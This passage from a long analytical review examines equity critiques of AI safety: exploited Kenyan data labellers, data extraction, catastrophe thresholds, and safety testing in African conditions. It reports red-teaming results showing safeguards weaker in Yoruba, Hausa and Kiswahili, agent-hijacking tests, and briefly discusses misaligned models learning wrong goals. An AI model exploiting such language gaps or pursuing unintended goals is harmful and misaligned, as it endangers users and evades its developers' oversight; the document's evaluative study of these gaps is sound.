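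Four testimonies cannot show how common such harm was on the project, but similar work is known to have such effects. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* lists panic attacks, post-traumatic stress disorder and substance dependence among the effects.

The arrangement ended in a dispute about images. In February 2022, Sama began collecting sexual and violent pictures for OpenAI in a separate pilot project, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document classed some as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication, and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. But employees told Perrigo that managers had attributed the cancellation to TIME's investigation that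 month into Sama's moderation of Facebook posts.

Sama moved most of the labellers to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. When managers said they no longer wanted to expose staff to such content, the workers replied that the work was how they provided for their families. OpenAI later said the contracts were worth about $150,000.

### Specialists, automatic grading and the work that remains

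Developers now spend heavily on experts. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese report from 凤凰网, attributes this to the limits of general ratings, which made models good at sounding clever but not reliable enough to be useful. Programming was an exception because a computer can check automatically whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error without a human rating each attempt. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write detailed criteria for what makes one good.

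Mercor, a company that recruits these professionals, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, which PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives as the rate for work with no client involved. Models have also taken over some of the writing. They generated about 40% of the text on which Microsoft trained its small Phi-4 model, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026).

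But routine data work has not disappeared. In December 2025, Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, of whom 120 labelled data and 67 moderated content. Sixty saw graphic material every day, and workers with more exposure did not consistently earn more. Fifty-one said they had at some point worked directly for OpenAI. This figure is uncertain because developers usually buy data work through intermediaries, and the questionnaire did not separate current from past jobs. The respondents came from a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, so they may not be typical of Kenyan data workers.

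The jobs are insecure as well as badly paid. In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract (Associated Press, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*, 2026). One of them, who had worked for Sama for over a decade and trained Meta's AI systems, said she earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax, or about $230 (Arends, *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, 2026). In dollars, this is slightly less than the salary and bonus of a junior labeller on the OpenAI project four years earlier.

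The Kenyan figures in the table come from Perrigo and from Wilson and colleagues, and the lawyer's rate comes from PYMNTS. The two averages are Mercor's own figures, reported in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on what doctors and lawyers earn from training AI.

| Work | Reported pay |
|---|---|
| Junior labelling for OpenAI at Sama, Nairobi, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax |
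| Data work in Kenya, December 2025 | Most often $200 to $300 a month |
| AI training, average from job websites, 2026 | $31 an hour |
| Expert work through Mercor, 2026 | $111 an hour on average |
| Civil rights lawyer, October 2026 | $400 an hour, as advertised |

At 40 hours a week, $200 to $300 a month is between $1.15 and $1.73 an hour. The average of $31 probably reflects wages in rich countries, because it comes from American job websites. Dagens PS also mentions data workers who report earning as little as three euros an hour.

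Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the labour behind a current frontier model comes from poorer countries. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's investigation for the Dutch research centre SOMO, used public sources to identify at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Twenty are headquartered in the United States, though they often recruit elsewhere. The list does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux and Kgomo, 2025) found data work in 43 of 55 African countries, mostly for North American and European clients, but it doesn't show how much of that work goes into frontier models.

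OpenAI once disclosed the nationalities of some of its raters. Of the 19 who answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45% of the raters surveyed were American and 30% Filipino. Both samples are tiny and predate ChatGPT. Companies now usually do not even name their suppliers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive*.

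Some workers have organised. In 2025, Kenya's Data Labelers Association was considering legal action against the platform Remotasks. Its members complained that Remotasks had suddenly cut off their access in March 2024 while it still owed them money (AFP, 2025). The platform's parent company said it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. In April 2025, content moderators launched a trade union alliance across nine countries (The Nation, 2025).

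In the largest lawsuit, about 185 former Facebook moderators accuse Meta, Sama and a later contractor of exploitation and psychological harm, and are seeking $1.6 billion. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it did not employ the moderators, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 (TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*). The case was still before the labour court in Nairobi in October 2026 (Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*, 2026). The moderators removed posts from a social network and did not train an AI filter, but if they win, it will be harder for an AI developer to argue, as OpenAI did, that pay and counselling were the contractor's responsibility.

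### Where the data comes from

The data that goes into frontier models is of several kinds, and the charge of extraction fits some of them better than others.

Most of what poorer countries supply is text from the web. Wilson and colleagues examined public datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. English made up 57% of the volume of the text datasets that state a language, and 42% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers often use for training, though only 18% of the world's people speak it. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish were under-represented. These shares are an imperfect guide to how much poorer countries contribute, because a Nigerian newspaper in English counts as English and a page in Spanish may come from Spain or Peru. Frontier developers also rarely reveal what is in their training data.

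Platform data, such as posts and photographs on social networks, fits the charge of extraction better. Facebook has more users in India than in any other country, about 384 million in January 2025, while most of Meta's revenue and infrastructure is in the United States. But the number of users doesn't show how much of what they post ends up in a frontier model.

Organisations collect local-language data deliberately because the web has so little of it. The quantities are small, but the recordings may be hard to replace, so their owners have more reason to care about the terms on which they share them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, used its archive to build a speech recognition tool and refuses to give the data to large technology companies. In *Data Rich*, an interview about the phrase some people use to describe poorer countries, Hao (2026) presents this project as a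 model for others.

Users' conversations with chatbots are valuable because they show what people ask for. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model partly on prompts that customers had typed, and about 96% of their dataset was in English. More recently, a Mercor contractor told a reporter in 凤凰网 that she was paid to grade conversations between a chatbot and real users. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English, and presumably they were not paid. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) gathered complete chat histories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but it recruited them through a crowdsourcing platform, so it cannot show what share of all conversations these countries produce. No published figure gives these countries' share of the conversations that developers use for training.

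Poorer countries supply some of every kind of data, but the evidence suggests that their share of web text is much smaller than their share of the world's population. This weakens any accusation of extraction that depends on how much data they supply. If developers removed all text from Malawi from a model's training data, the model would probably be worse at answering Malawians and about as good at everything else.

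Poorer countries' under-representation in training data doesn't weaken objections to the terms on which companies obtain that data. A company that copies a writer's work without asking treats her the same way however many others it copies. But American writers can object on the same grounds as Kenyan ones.

Under-representation does support the complaint about exclusion, that models serve people in poorer countries badly. Fixing exclusion would mean collecting more data from these countries, whereas critics of extraction want companies to take less or pay for what they take. Hao warns that governments which offer data in exchange for a say give richer countries even more power over them. She cites Te Hiku's leaders, who say that companies take their data and try to sell it back to them as a service.

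Hao would resolve the conflict with small, specialised models controlled by the communities that use them. This would work for transcribing Māori radio, but it wouldn't give a community anything like a frontier model or protect the community from frontier models.

### Do the defences of cheap data work succeed?

The usual defence is that the work pays better than the alternatives. According to the Associated Press, Sama has said that it offered moderators four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support. That claim is hard to reconcile with pay on the OpenAI project, where even the top of Sama's own range was about two and a half times the minimum wage for a receptionist, though Sama may have meant another job or another minimum. Still, many people clearly want such jobs. Wilson and colleagues cite a figure that two thirds of young Kenyans are unemployed, and the labellers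 themselves objected when Sama stopped the work.

But an exchange can benefit both sides and still be unfair. A driver stranded in the desert gains by paying $5,000 for a tow, but the tow truck's owner is still exploiting him. In the Kenyan case, a critic could accept that labelling was better than unemployment and still object to the pay and the inadequate counselling. The labellers needed better terms. Refusing to buy their labour is a poor remedy because it would leave them even worse off, as the driver would be if the truck drove away.

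The workers' consent, which defenders can also cite, counts for more when people know what they are agreeing to and can stop. OpenAI evidently thought this mattered, since it said it had understood that workers could opt out. The court in the Facebook case has not yet ruled on whether recruiters told moderators enough about the job before they accepted it. Confidentiality agreements make informed consent harder, because people who have done the work may be unable to warn those who are considering it. A worker quoted by AFP could not name the employer that she said owed her about $900.

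A developer might also argue that labels make up too little of a frontier model's cost for its success to depend on underpaying for them. There is no published figure for labour's share of training costs, but the Sama contracts were certainly small compared with the $10 billion investment from Microsoft that OpenAI was reportedly discussing at the time of Perrigo's article. This is a good reply to the claim that OpenAI grew rich on cheap Kenyan labour, but it doesn't answer the charge of exploitation, because doubling the rate would have cost OpenAI at most another $200,000.

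However, Sama might have kept the extra money, and suppliers that raise their prices risk losing the contract. Silva describes how American raters working on Google's AI for the contractor Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour in 2023. Google ended the contract the following year, citing efficiency, and moved the work to other suppliers.

Appen's raters were Americans, so they don't fit the picture of rich countries exploiting poor ones. The American trade union CWA and its partners surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, interviewed 15, and found that the poor conditions known from poorer countries were widespread there too. The Alphabet Workers Union concludes that the industry is driving a race to the bottom everywhere. But the research project Fairwork, as summarised by Silva, found substantially worse conditions in poorer countries, even for people doing the same tasks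 for the same client. One would expect both findings if companies pay as little as workers' bargaining power allows and workers have less of that power where other jobs are scarce.

### What follows for safety institutions

Even if the Kenyan labellers were exploited, the British state institute that tests OpenAI's models had no part in it, because the institute was founded more than a year and a half after Sama delivered its last batch of labels. Arguing that testing later models taints the institute requires one of two premises.

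Even if exploited workers produce bad labels, the institute's findings would be unreliable only if it relied on similar labels to mark its own tests. An institute tests the finished system. If careless labelling left gaps in a filter, testers who spend weeks trying to get round it have a good chance of finding them, which would be a reason to value the institute more.

The other premise, that the institute is complicit, may be true indirectly. If testers report that a filter misses certain requests, the developer may order thousands of new examples, and a contractor may hire people to read them. The institute would then have helped create demand for harmful work. It would be blameworthy only if it could also have foreseen the harm and done something about it with reasonable effort. After the Sama case, it should be able to foresee the harm, and it could at least ask developers how they obtain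 their labels. If it never asks, critics can fairly blame it, but its findings about the model would be just as accurate.

It is easier to argue that companies' safety frameworks should include duties to their workers. One reason would be that bad working conditions weaken safeguards, and there is some evidence that they affect labels. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, reports that the threat of non-payment leads workers in poorer countries to suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions produced inconsistent labels, which impaired the filter. In the Kenyan case, a labeller asked OpenAI whether an ambiguous story counted as sexual violence, and the document Perrigo saw records no answer.

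None of this shows that low pay has caused a filter to miss a dangerous request. OpenAI also audited its labels and had annotators redo suspicious batches, which would correct some errors regardless of their cause. But a company that relies on a filter to justify releasing a model should be able to explain why its labels are trustworthy, and that explanation should include the conditions in which people made them.

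A different argument appeals to fairness. A city that hires people to handle toxic waste owes them protective equipment, even if they would do the job equally well without it. Likewise, if a developer pays people to read about torture so that others don't have to, it owes them proper counselling and a real chance to stop. This argument is more secure because it doesn't require a link between working conditions and catastrophe, but for the same reason it doesn't explain why the duty belongs in a framework for catastrophic risk. Silva asks instead for checks on labour conditions across the entire supply chain, and for governments to apply their existing labour laws.

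One argument for relying on developers' frameworks is that local labour laws often fail. A labour organiser in Nairobi told Arends that Kenya's government lags behind on protecting workers because it wants to attract outsourcing companies. A developer's framework would cover its contracts in any country, even where local inspectors are weak. But companies largely enforce these frameworks themselves, so the labellers would depend on their employer's client choosing to comply.

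## Do safety tests miss catastrophes that would happen in poorer countries?

Someone could fully accept the aim of preventing catastrophe and still object that the institutions pursue it mainly on behalf of rich countries. Ireri and colleagues make this objection in detail, arguing that testers design most safety evaluations around Western conditions.

### Why a result may not carry over

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, according to Ireri and colleagues, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people. The World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage.

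Suppose testers find that a model is safe in a hospital where a doctor checks its advice. In a clinic where one nurse sees every patient, perhaps nobody will check it. The model would give the same advice in both places, but the test result would apply only to the hospital. Researchers who study fairness in software call this the "portability trap". They also describe a "framing trap", in which testers examine a model's outputs but leave out the people, equipment and institutions around it.

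One could object that African doctors also learn from Western research and aren't considered unsafe for it. Ireri and colleagues answer that doctors adapt to their patients through practice, whereas a model may not adapt without deliberate training. This is a good answer if the model works alone, but a weaker one if a nurse uses it, because the nurse can supply some of the local knowledge it lacks.

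How well a result carries over to poorer countries also depends on the kind of test. A model's ability to design a pathogen doesn't depend on where it is used, so a capability evaluation should give the same result everywhere, though the implications may differ. A model that can only exploit old, well-known software flaws is little threat to a bank that updates its systems every week, but it could shut down a hospital network that nobody has updated for years. A developer that sets its threshold with the bank in mind will release the model. Control evaluations are the most sensitive to local conditions, because they often assume that a human supervisor is online and has the authority to stop the system.

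Ireri and colleagues also argue from how little any test can cover. They quote Grey and Segerie, who ask how testers who explore 0.001% of the possible interactions could be confident of having found the most dangerous ones. They answer that testers can't be, and should therefore cover more. But this is a reason to test more of everything. The case for prioritizing African conditions needs evidence that disaster is more likely there, or that testers now neglect those conditions more than others.

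### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Ireri and colleagues try to show this with a framework from disaster research. In it, harm occurs only when three things are present: a hazard (a source of danger), a vulnerability (a weakness that lets the danger do harm), and exposure (the extent to which people and systems come into contact with the danger).

One example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. The campaign used much the same strategy of sustained spraying everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the disease was the same but health systems were weaker and the affected areas were large. In some places, reducing the number of cases might have been a better goal than eradication. The planners had studied the disease and extrapolated from early successes in other conditions.

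Much of Africa is highly vulnerable because its essential services are strained and depend on one another. A power failure may also stop water pumps, clinic refrigerators and the phone network. The region's exposure to AI failures is less clear, because most Africans are still offline and a clinic that keeps paper records doesn't stop working when an AI system does. Poverty therefore makes these countries more vulnerable to some AI disasters and less exposed to others. But as the clinic project illustrates, exposure is growing, and it may grow faster than electricity grids improve.

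The framework adds two requirements to exclude ordinary misfortunes. The first is amplification, meaning the harm would not have reached a critical level without frontier AI. If a massacre would have killed 50 people anyway, but AI raises the toll to 5,000, the harm qualifies. The second is suddenness. A thousand deaths over a decade would not count, even if AI caused them all, because societies usually have time to notice slow harms and respond.

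### One pathway, step by step

Ireri and colleagues outline several routes to severe harm. Incitement to mass violence is a useful one to examine because it depends so much on the local setting.

The hazard is an armed group or politician who uses a frontier model to produce large amounts of incitement, each piece tailored to a particular ethnic or political division. The vulnerability is that the country has old grievances, few fact-checkers and police who can't or won't intervene. Exposure extends beyond internet users, because the material can also spread by radio, text message and word of mouth.

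The next step is to check the outcome against a threshold, which Ireri and colleagues set at the death or grave injury of thousands of people over months, or hundreds within weeks. They chose these numbers by looking at recent atrocities. In November 2020, attackers killed hundreds of civilians in Axum, Ethiopia, in about 24 hours. Côte d'Ivoire's post-election crisis killed at least 3,000 people in five months. Both meet the threshold, but Burundi's political crisis of 2015, which killed an estimated 700 to 1,000 people within a year, probably would not. A wave of killings set off by incitement could easily meet it, and would be sudden.

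Amplification is much harder to establish. The attackers in Axum did not need a language model, and a speaker with a microphone can incite a crowd without one. AI would add to the violence only if a shortage of persuasive material had been limiting it, for example because the instigators couldn't write for 20 communities in 20 languages before the authorities reacted. That is possible, but the availability of weapons or a commander's orders may matter more.

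If the pathway still looks plausible after these steps, testers could measure whether a model produces incitement about specific local divisions, and whether it does so better or faster than a person could. Such tests could fit developers' frameworks to some extent, since Google DeepMind's already lists harmful manipulation among its severe risks. But a tester who doesn't know the local divisions would struggle to recognise a dangerous answer.

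The argument for separate African tests is weaker for biological weapons, because developers already test whether a model can help make them, and a model that can is dangerous everywhere. Strained hospitals and weak oversight would make an outbreak worse, and it is easier to show that a model adds to the danger because few people have the necessary skills. But an African test would mainly add languages and a more realistic estimate of the death toll.

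### Modelling threats with little money

Ireri and colleagues recommend methods that a small research group could use to decide which pathways deserve a test. Reference class forecasting needs the fewest resources. Researchers look at what happened in similar cases, which they could do without fieldwork, and adjust for what is new. Myanmar would be an obvious case for incitement. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) reports that internet access there rose from less than 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and that people used the new platforms to spread hate speech, which worsened ethnic violence. But the method works poorly for anything truly new, which is a serious limitation when the subject is frontier AI.

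Scenario planning is also cheap. Participants imagine several possible futures and ask whether a planned response would work in each. Local communities can take part in workshops without internet access. However, the method doesn't show how likely each scenario is.

Structured expert elicitation produces probabilities by asking experts for estimates and giving more weight to those who do well on test questions with known answers. Ireri and colleagues propose dividing the work, so that AI specialists estimate what models will be able to do, while African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts estimate the local consequences. This is sensible because few people know both AI and local conditions well.

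Ireri and colleagues prefer system-theoretic process analysis for countries with weak governments. This method treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst maps who or what is supposed to stop a system and asks how each could fail. For example, if a supervisor in Lagos can stop an AI agent only through an internet connection, the agent should halt by itself when the connection drops. The method suits the problem, but they admit that it takes a lot of resources and a thorough knowledge of the system, and countries with weak governments often lack both.

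Running the tests costs money too. Ireri and colleagues say fees for a project that needs 50 million tokens, or fragments of text, from a leading commercial model could reach $6,000 a month. But at the lowest price they quote, $10 per million, 50 million tokens would cost $500, so the obstacle may be smaller than they suggest. Running large open models privately is more expensive, because the hardware costs between $40,000 and $300,000 even second-hand. Ireri and colleagues suggest using small models for most of the work and expensive ones only for difficult cases. The British institute's testing software, Inspect, is open source, but it doesn't supply local data or realistic test conditions.

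### How large must a loss be?

The definitions of catastrophe also include monetary thresholds, and the same amount means very different things in different countries. Ireri and colleagues compare the following thresholds with their own.

| | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
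| Anthropic and OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands | 5% of a country's annual GDP |

The New York and Anthropic rows may be out of date, because New York has since finalised its act and Anthropic has rewritten the 2023 policy that its figures come from.

Ireri and colleagues compare the effects of a $200 billion loss on Kenya and Britain. Kenya, with a GDP of about $130 billion and foreign reserves of about $10 billion, would lose a year and a half's output. Its currency would probably collapse, and it would probably need an international bailout for decades. Britain, with a GDP of about $3.6 trillion, would lose 6% of a year's output and could pay from its reserves, insurance and borrowing. Britain would therefore recover from a loss that met a threshold in the hundreds of billions, while Kenya might not. A loss far below that threshold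 could still do Kenya terrible harm.

The table below applies the thresholds to their GDP figures and, for comparison, to a GDP of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States.

| | GDP | 5% of GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 122% | 243 times GDP |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 0.8% | 154% |
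| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 0.03% | 5.6% |
| Economy of $30 trillion | $30 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 0.003% | 0.7% |

For economies smaller than $20 billion, a threshold of 5 per cent of GDP is lower than the $1 billion threshold in the California and New York laws, so it includes losses that those laws would exclude. In São Tomé and Príncipe, a $500 million loss would equal more than half a year's output but fall below the state laws' threshold.

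In any larger economy, however, the relative threshold requires a bigger loss than the state laws do. A $2 billion loss in Kenya would count under both laws but not under the proposal meant to protect Kenya. The complaint about money is therefore strong against the companies' thresholds, but it applies to the state laws only for small economies. In the richest countries, the proposal requires a bigger loss than even the companies' thresholds do, because $1 trillion is less than 5% of a $30 trillion economy.

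Counting losses country by country can also miss a catastrophe spread across many countries. A cyberattack that cost every African country 4% of its GDP would not cross any country's threshold. The obvious solution is to count a loss if it exceeds a fixed amount or a share of GDP, whichever is lower. This would protect small economies without loosening the test for large ones.

Death thresholds need no such adjustment, because fifty deaths count the same in São Tomé as in San Francisco, which is surely right if the point is to protect people. Some researchers on global catastrophes set their threshold as a share of the population, such as 10%, but they apply it to the whole world and are interested in threats to civilisation. The laws set a lower death threshold than Ireri and colleagues, who require thousands of deaths, or hundreds within weeks, and so would miss an attack that killed 60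 people.

It's unclear how much a lower loss threshold would change in practice. A developer's testers usually ask whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and they can't calculate the loss to a particular country. But the definition of a catastrophe affects which scenarios they consider. A threshold of $41 million would give them a reason to study an attack on the one bank that handles a small country's salaries, which they don't have if only losses in the hundreds of billions count.

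### Safeguards in other languages

More measurements support the language part of the objection than any other part. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but complies in Yoruba, testing it only in English makes it look safer than it is.

The international network of state institutes has tested this in two joint exercises, and Kenya took part in both. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the one led by Singapore. The institutes gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around the model's rules. Human annotators judged whether each response was safe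 and relevant.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. On privacy, responses in English were worse than those in other languages. The gaps were largest for prompts designed to get around the rules, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

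Japan and South Korea are rich countries, so a country's wealth does not fully explain weak safeguards. The choice of model also mattered a lot. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. The Kenyan annotators found that Kiswahili responses were more often confused than English ones, and that some gave part of the harmful information before refusing.

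The other exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, which two models attempted in nine languages. Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay. An agent passed if it refused a harmful task or handled a harmless one safely. On average, one model passed about 46% of the time and the other about 23%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern by language. The pass rate in Kiswahili was 35%, close to the average.

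The overall scores hide differences between types of test. When a user openly asked for something harmful, the two models together refused 23% of the time in Kiswahili. The same report's figures work out to about 41% in English and 28% in Mandarin. But when an outsider tried to hijack an agent doing a harmless task, the models did better in Kiswahili, passing 55% of the time compared with just under 40% in English. In the 13 fraud tasks of this kind, one model passed every time in Kiswahili and the other never did.

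These figures are rough. Testers ran each task only once per model and language, different annotators judged different languages, and some agents failed because a translated tool didn't work. The tests are also older than the reports on them, which are the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (February 2025) and its page on the agent exercise, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (July 2025). Developers have since released far more capable models, whose safeguards may be better or worse.

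Kiswahili is also one of Africa's best-supported languages. *TukaBench* (2026), a test of safeguards in African languages, found that Kiswahili had the strongest explicit refusals, while models failed more often in languages with less training data. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), three open models never refused a harmful prompt in Yoruba, although they refused many in English. The refusal rate of GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English.

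Those models often did little harm in Yoruba anyway, because they didn't understand the request. The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model appeared to refuse all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, but a second model, acting as judge, rated 96% of these refusals as low quality. The first model wrote Hausa so badly that it was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless prompts. Automatic graders can add to these errors by misidentifying refusals. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two programs that detect refusals, using a score that reaches 100 only if a program finds every refusal with no false alarms. The program trained on African languages scored over 90, and an existing one without that training scored under 70.

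A model that can't write Hausa can't give anyone useful instructions in Hausa, so its incompetence offers some protection. But that incompetence also makes the model useless to honest Hausa speakers, and it will disappear as developers improve the model, so safety has to improve at the same time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash shows that this is possible, since it understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and its safeguards mostly held in all three.

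None of these results is about catastrophe directly. The prompts in the Singapore-led exercise did not include biological weapons, and the multilingual agent tasks covered only fraud and leaks. Still, they show that a safeguard that works in English may not work in another language. If that is also true of the safeguards against weapons advice, people everywhere are in danger, because anyone could exploit the gap and a pathogen would spread across borders.

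### Would AI go wrong differently in Africa?

The dangers discussed so far come from people who misuse a model or from the conditions around it. An AI system might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Ireri and colleagues conclude that misalignment probably couldn't happen in a distinctively African way.

They reason that developers everywhere train models with the same mathematics and similar designs, so a model that learns to exploit a flaw in its training objective will do so in Lagos as well as in London. African data does differ from Western data, but they regard both as samples of the same human behaviour. Using a model in Africa does create distributional shift, a gap between the conditions in which a model learned and those in which people use it. A model may have learned the wrong goal without anyone noticing, because the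 wrong goal and the right one led to the same behaviour in training. An unfamiliar language or a sudden shortage could make the two goals lead to different behaviour.

This concession limits the claim that Africa needs its own theory of misalignment, but it barely weakens the case for testing there. A car with a faulty brake may pass every inspection in a flat country and crash in the mountains. The fault could cause a crash elsewhere too, so finding it through mountain testing would have made drivers everywhere safer. If AI systems have similar faults, developers would have a selfish reason to test under African conditions. But the same reasoning would favour testing in any unfamiliar setting, and a developer might simulate one more cheaply.

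### Has anything like this happened?

Ireri and colleagues name no case in which frontier AI caused harm above their threshold. The closest candidates come from Segun and colleagues, who say AI-generated material inflamed ethnic divisions during the Tigray War and Kenya's 2022 election. They don't estimate how many people would have lived without it. The Tigray War also ended in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it's doubtful that frontier AI in today's sense played much part. These cases show that the vulnerability exists, but they don't pass the test of amplification.

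The evidence of small-scale misuse is stronger. Segun and colleagues cite a report in which OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about Ghana's presidential election. Nobody claims that this led to mass violence.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence against the prediction. Frontier models are recent, few African hospitals or power companies depend on them yet, and tests exist to catch dangers before they cause a disaster. But the same could be said of almost any predicted disaster, so this argument doesn't count in favour of the prediction.

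Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Testers could take an evaluation that a developer already relies on and run it twice, once under the usual conditions and once with an unreliable connection, an overworked supervisor and users who mix languages. If the second run would have changed the release decision, the institutions are missing something by their own standards. If it rarely would, the usual tests apply to these settings better than Ireri and colleagues fear. They report no such comparison, and the multilingual exercises varied the language but did not test how a clinic or a power company would cope with the model's mistakes.

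## Should institutions built for catastrophe also answer for everyday harms?

Testing models under African conditions would make catastrophic-risk institutions better at their existing job, but some critics think that job is too narrow. AI already deprives people of loans, benefits and correct medical instructions, and the bodies that test frontier models for weapons and cyberattack risks mostly leave such harms to others.

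### Safe models in unsafe settings

At the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that safety travels with the technology when countries align how they test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility. Liz Orembo, who works for Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, thinks safety often doesn't travel with it. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks. A model can pass every frontier evaluation and still do harm abroad because the institutions around it are different. Orembo accepts that the frontier dangers are legitimate concerns.

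Her explanation is that safety measures depend on conditions their designers take for granted. A transparency report protects people only where a journalist can read it, a data protection authority can investigate and a court can order a remedy. Suppose a lender uses software that does badly on applicants without payslips, and the developer discloses this in its documentation. In a country where most people have formal jobs and can appeal, the flaw affects few of them and somebody will probably correct it. But the disclosure may change nothing if most people work informally and the courts are weak.

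Orembo gives four examples of deployment risk: credit scoring that excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens can't refuse, automated welfare without an appeal, and medical translation in a language nobody tested. Only the last is likely to involve a frontier model. The identity scheme would be just as coercive if it ran on paper cards. So her argument covers two problems: frontier models that were tested without examining the conditions in which people would use them, and systems that were never frontier models, which no frontier institution had reason to examine.

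She also calls these harms "existential especially because of the nature of their slow violence". Slow violence is damage that builds up gradually. For example, a family that loses its only income may go hungry even though nothing dramatic happens on any particular day.

### The UN panel on unequal risk

Orembo cites the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, which 40 scientists wrote and the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July, ahead of a comprehensive report in 2027. The panel concludes that AI risks are unevenly distributed between countries and that many harms fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged. It thinks poorer countries are more exposed because they rely on foreign software, have less capacity to withstand or limit damage, and are missing from much of the data, which makes systems work worse there. Safeguards may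 also miss local forms of misuse. For example, a developer in California may not have thought of how a fraudster in East Africa might exploit mobile money in a local language.

One of the panel's examples is machine translation of Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Translations into or out of Tigrinya have changed "smallpox" to "syphilis", and a patient who had received intravenous antibiotics was told that they were insecticides. The panel doesn't say whether any patient was harmed.

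Its judgement about unequal risk is plausible, but it offers few comparisons between rich and poor countries. It supports its claim that poorer countries are disproportionately vulnerable to misuse with only a dataset of cultural stereotypes, which is weak evidence of how a country would cope with an attack. It reports that people have made sexualised deepfakes of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 poorer countries, but gives no matching figure for rich ones. The panel acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from high-income, English-language settings. Costa Rica's science minister made a similar point in Geneva, saying that concentrated infrastructure leads to concentrated evidence about risk. A lack of figures on harm in a country such as Eritrea therefore doesn't show that people there are safe.

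Orembo also credits the panel with warning that AI is least predictable in low-resource environments. The report's closest finding is only that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. But the panel does support her on method, saying that testers must evaluate the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and not just the model.

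The same report discusses the loss of control over AI agents and warns of catastrophic outcomes. A scientific panel can cover both kinds of harm fairly easily, because it mainly has to read more research and recruit members who understand it. A law can also cover both, as the European Union's AI Act does. To do the same, a state testing institute would need different staff and methods, and a right to inspect the banks and ministries that use AI.

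### Systems that nobody audits

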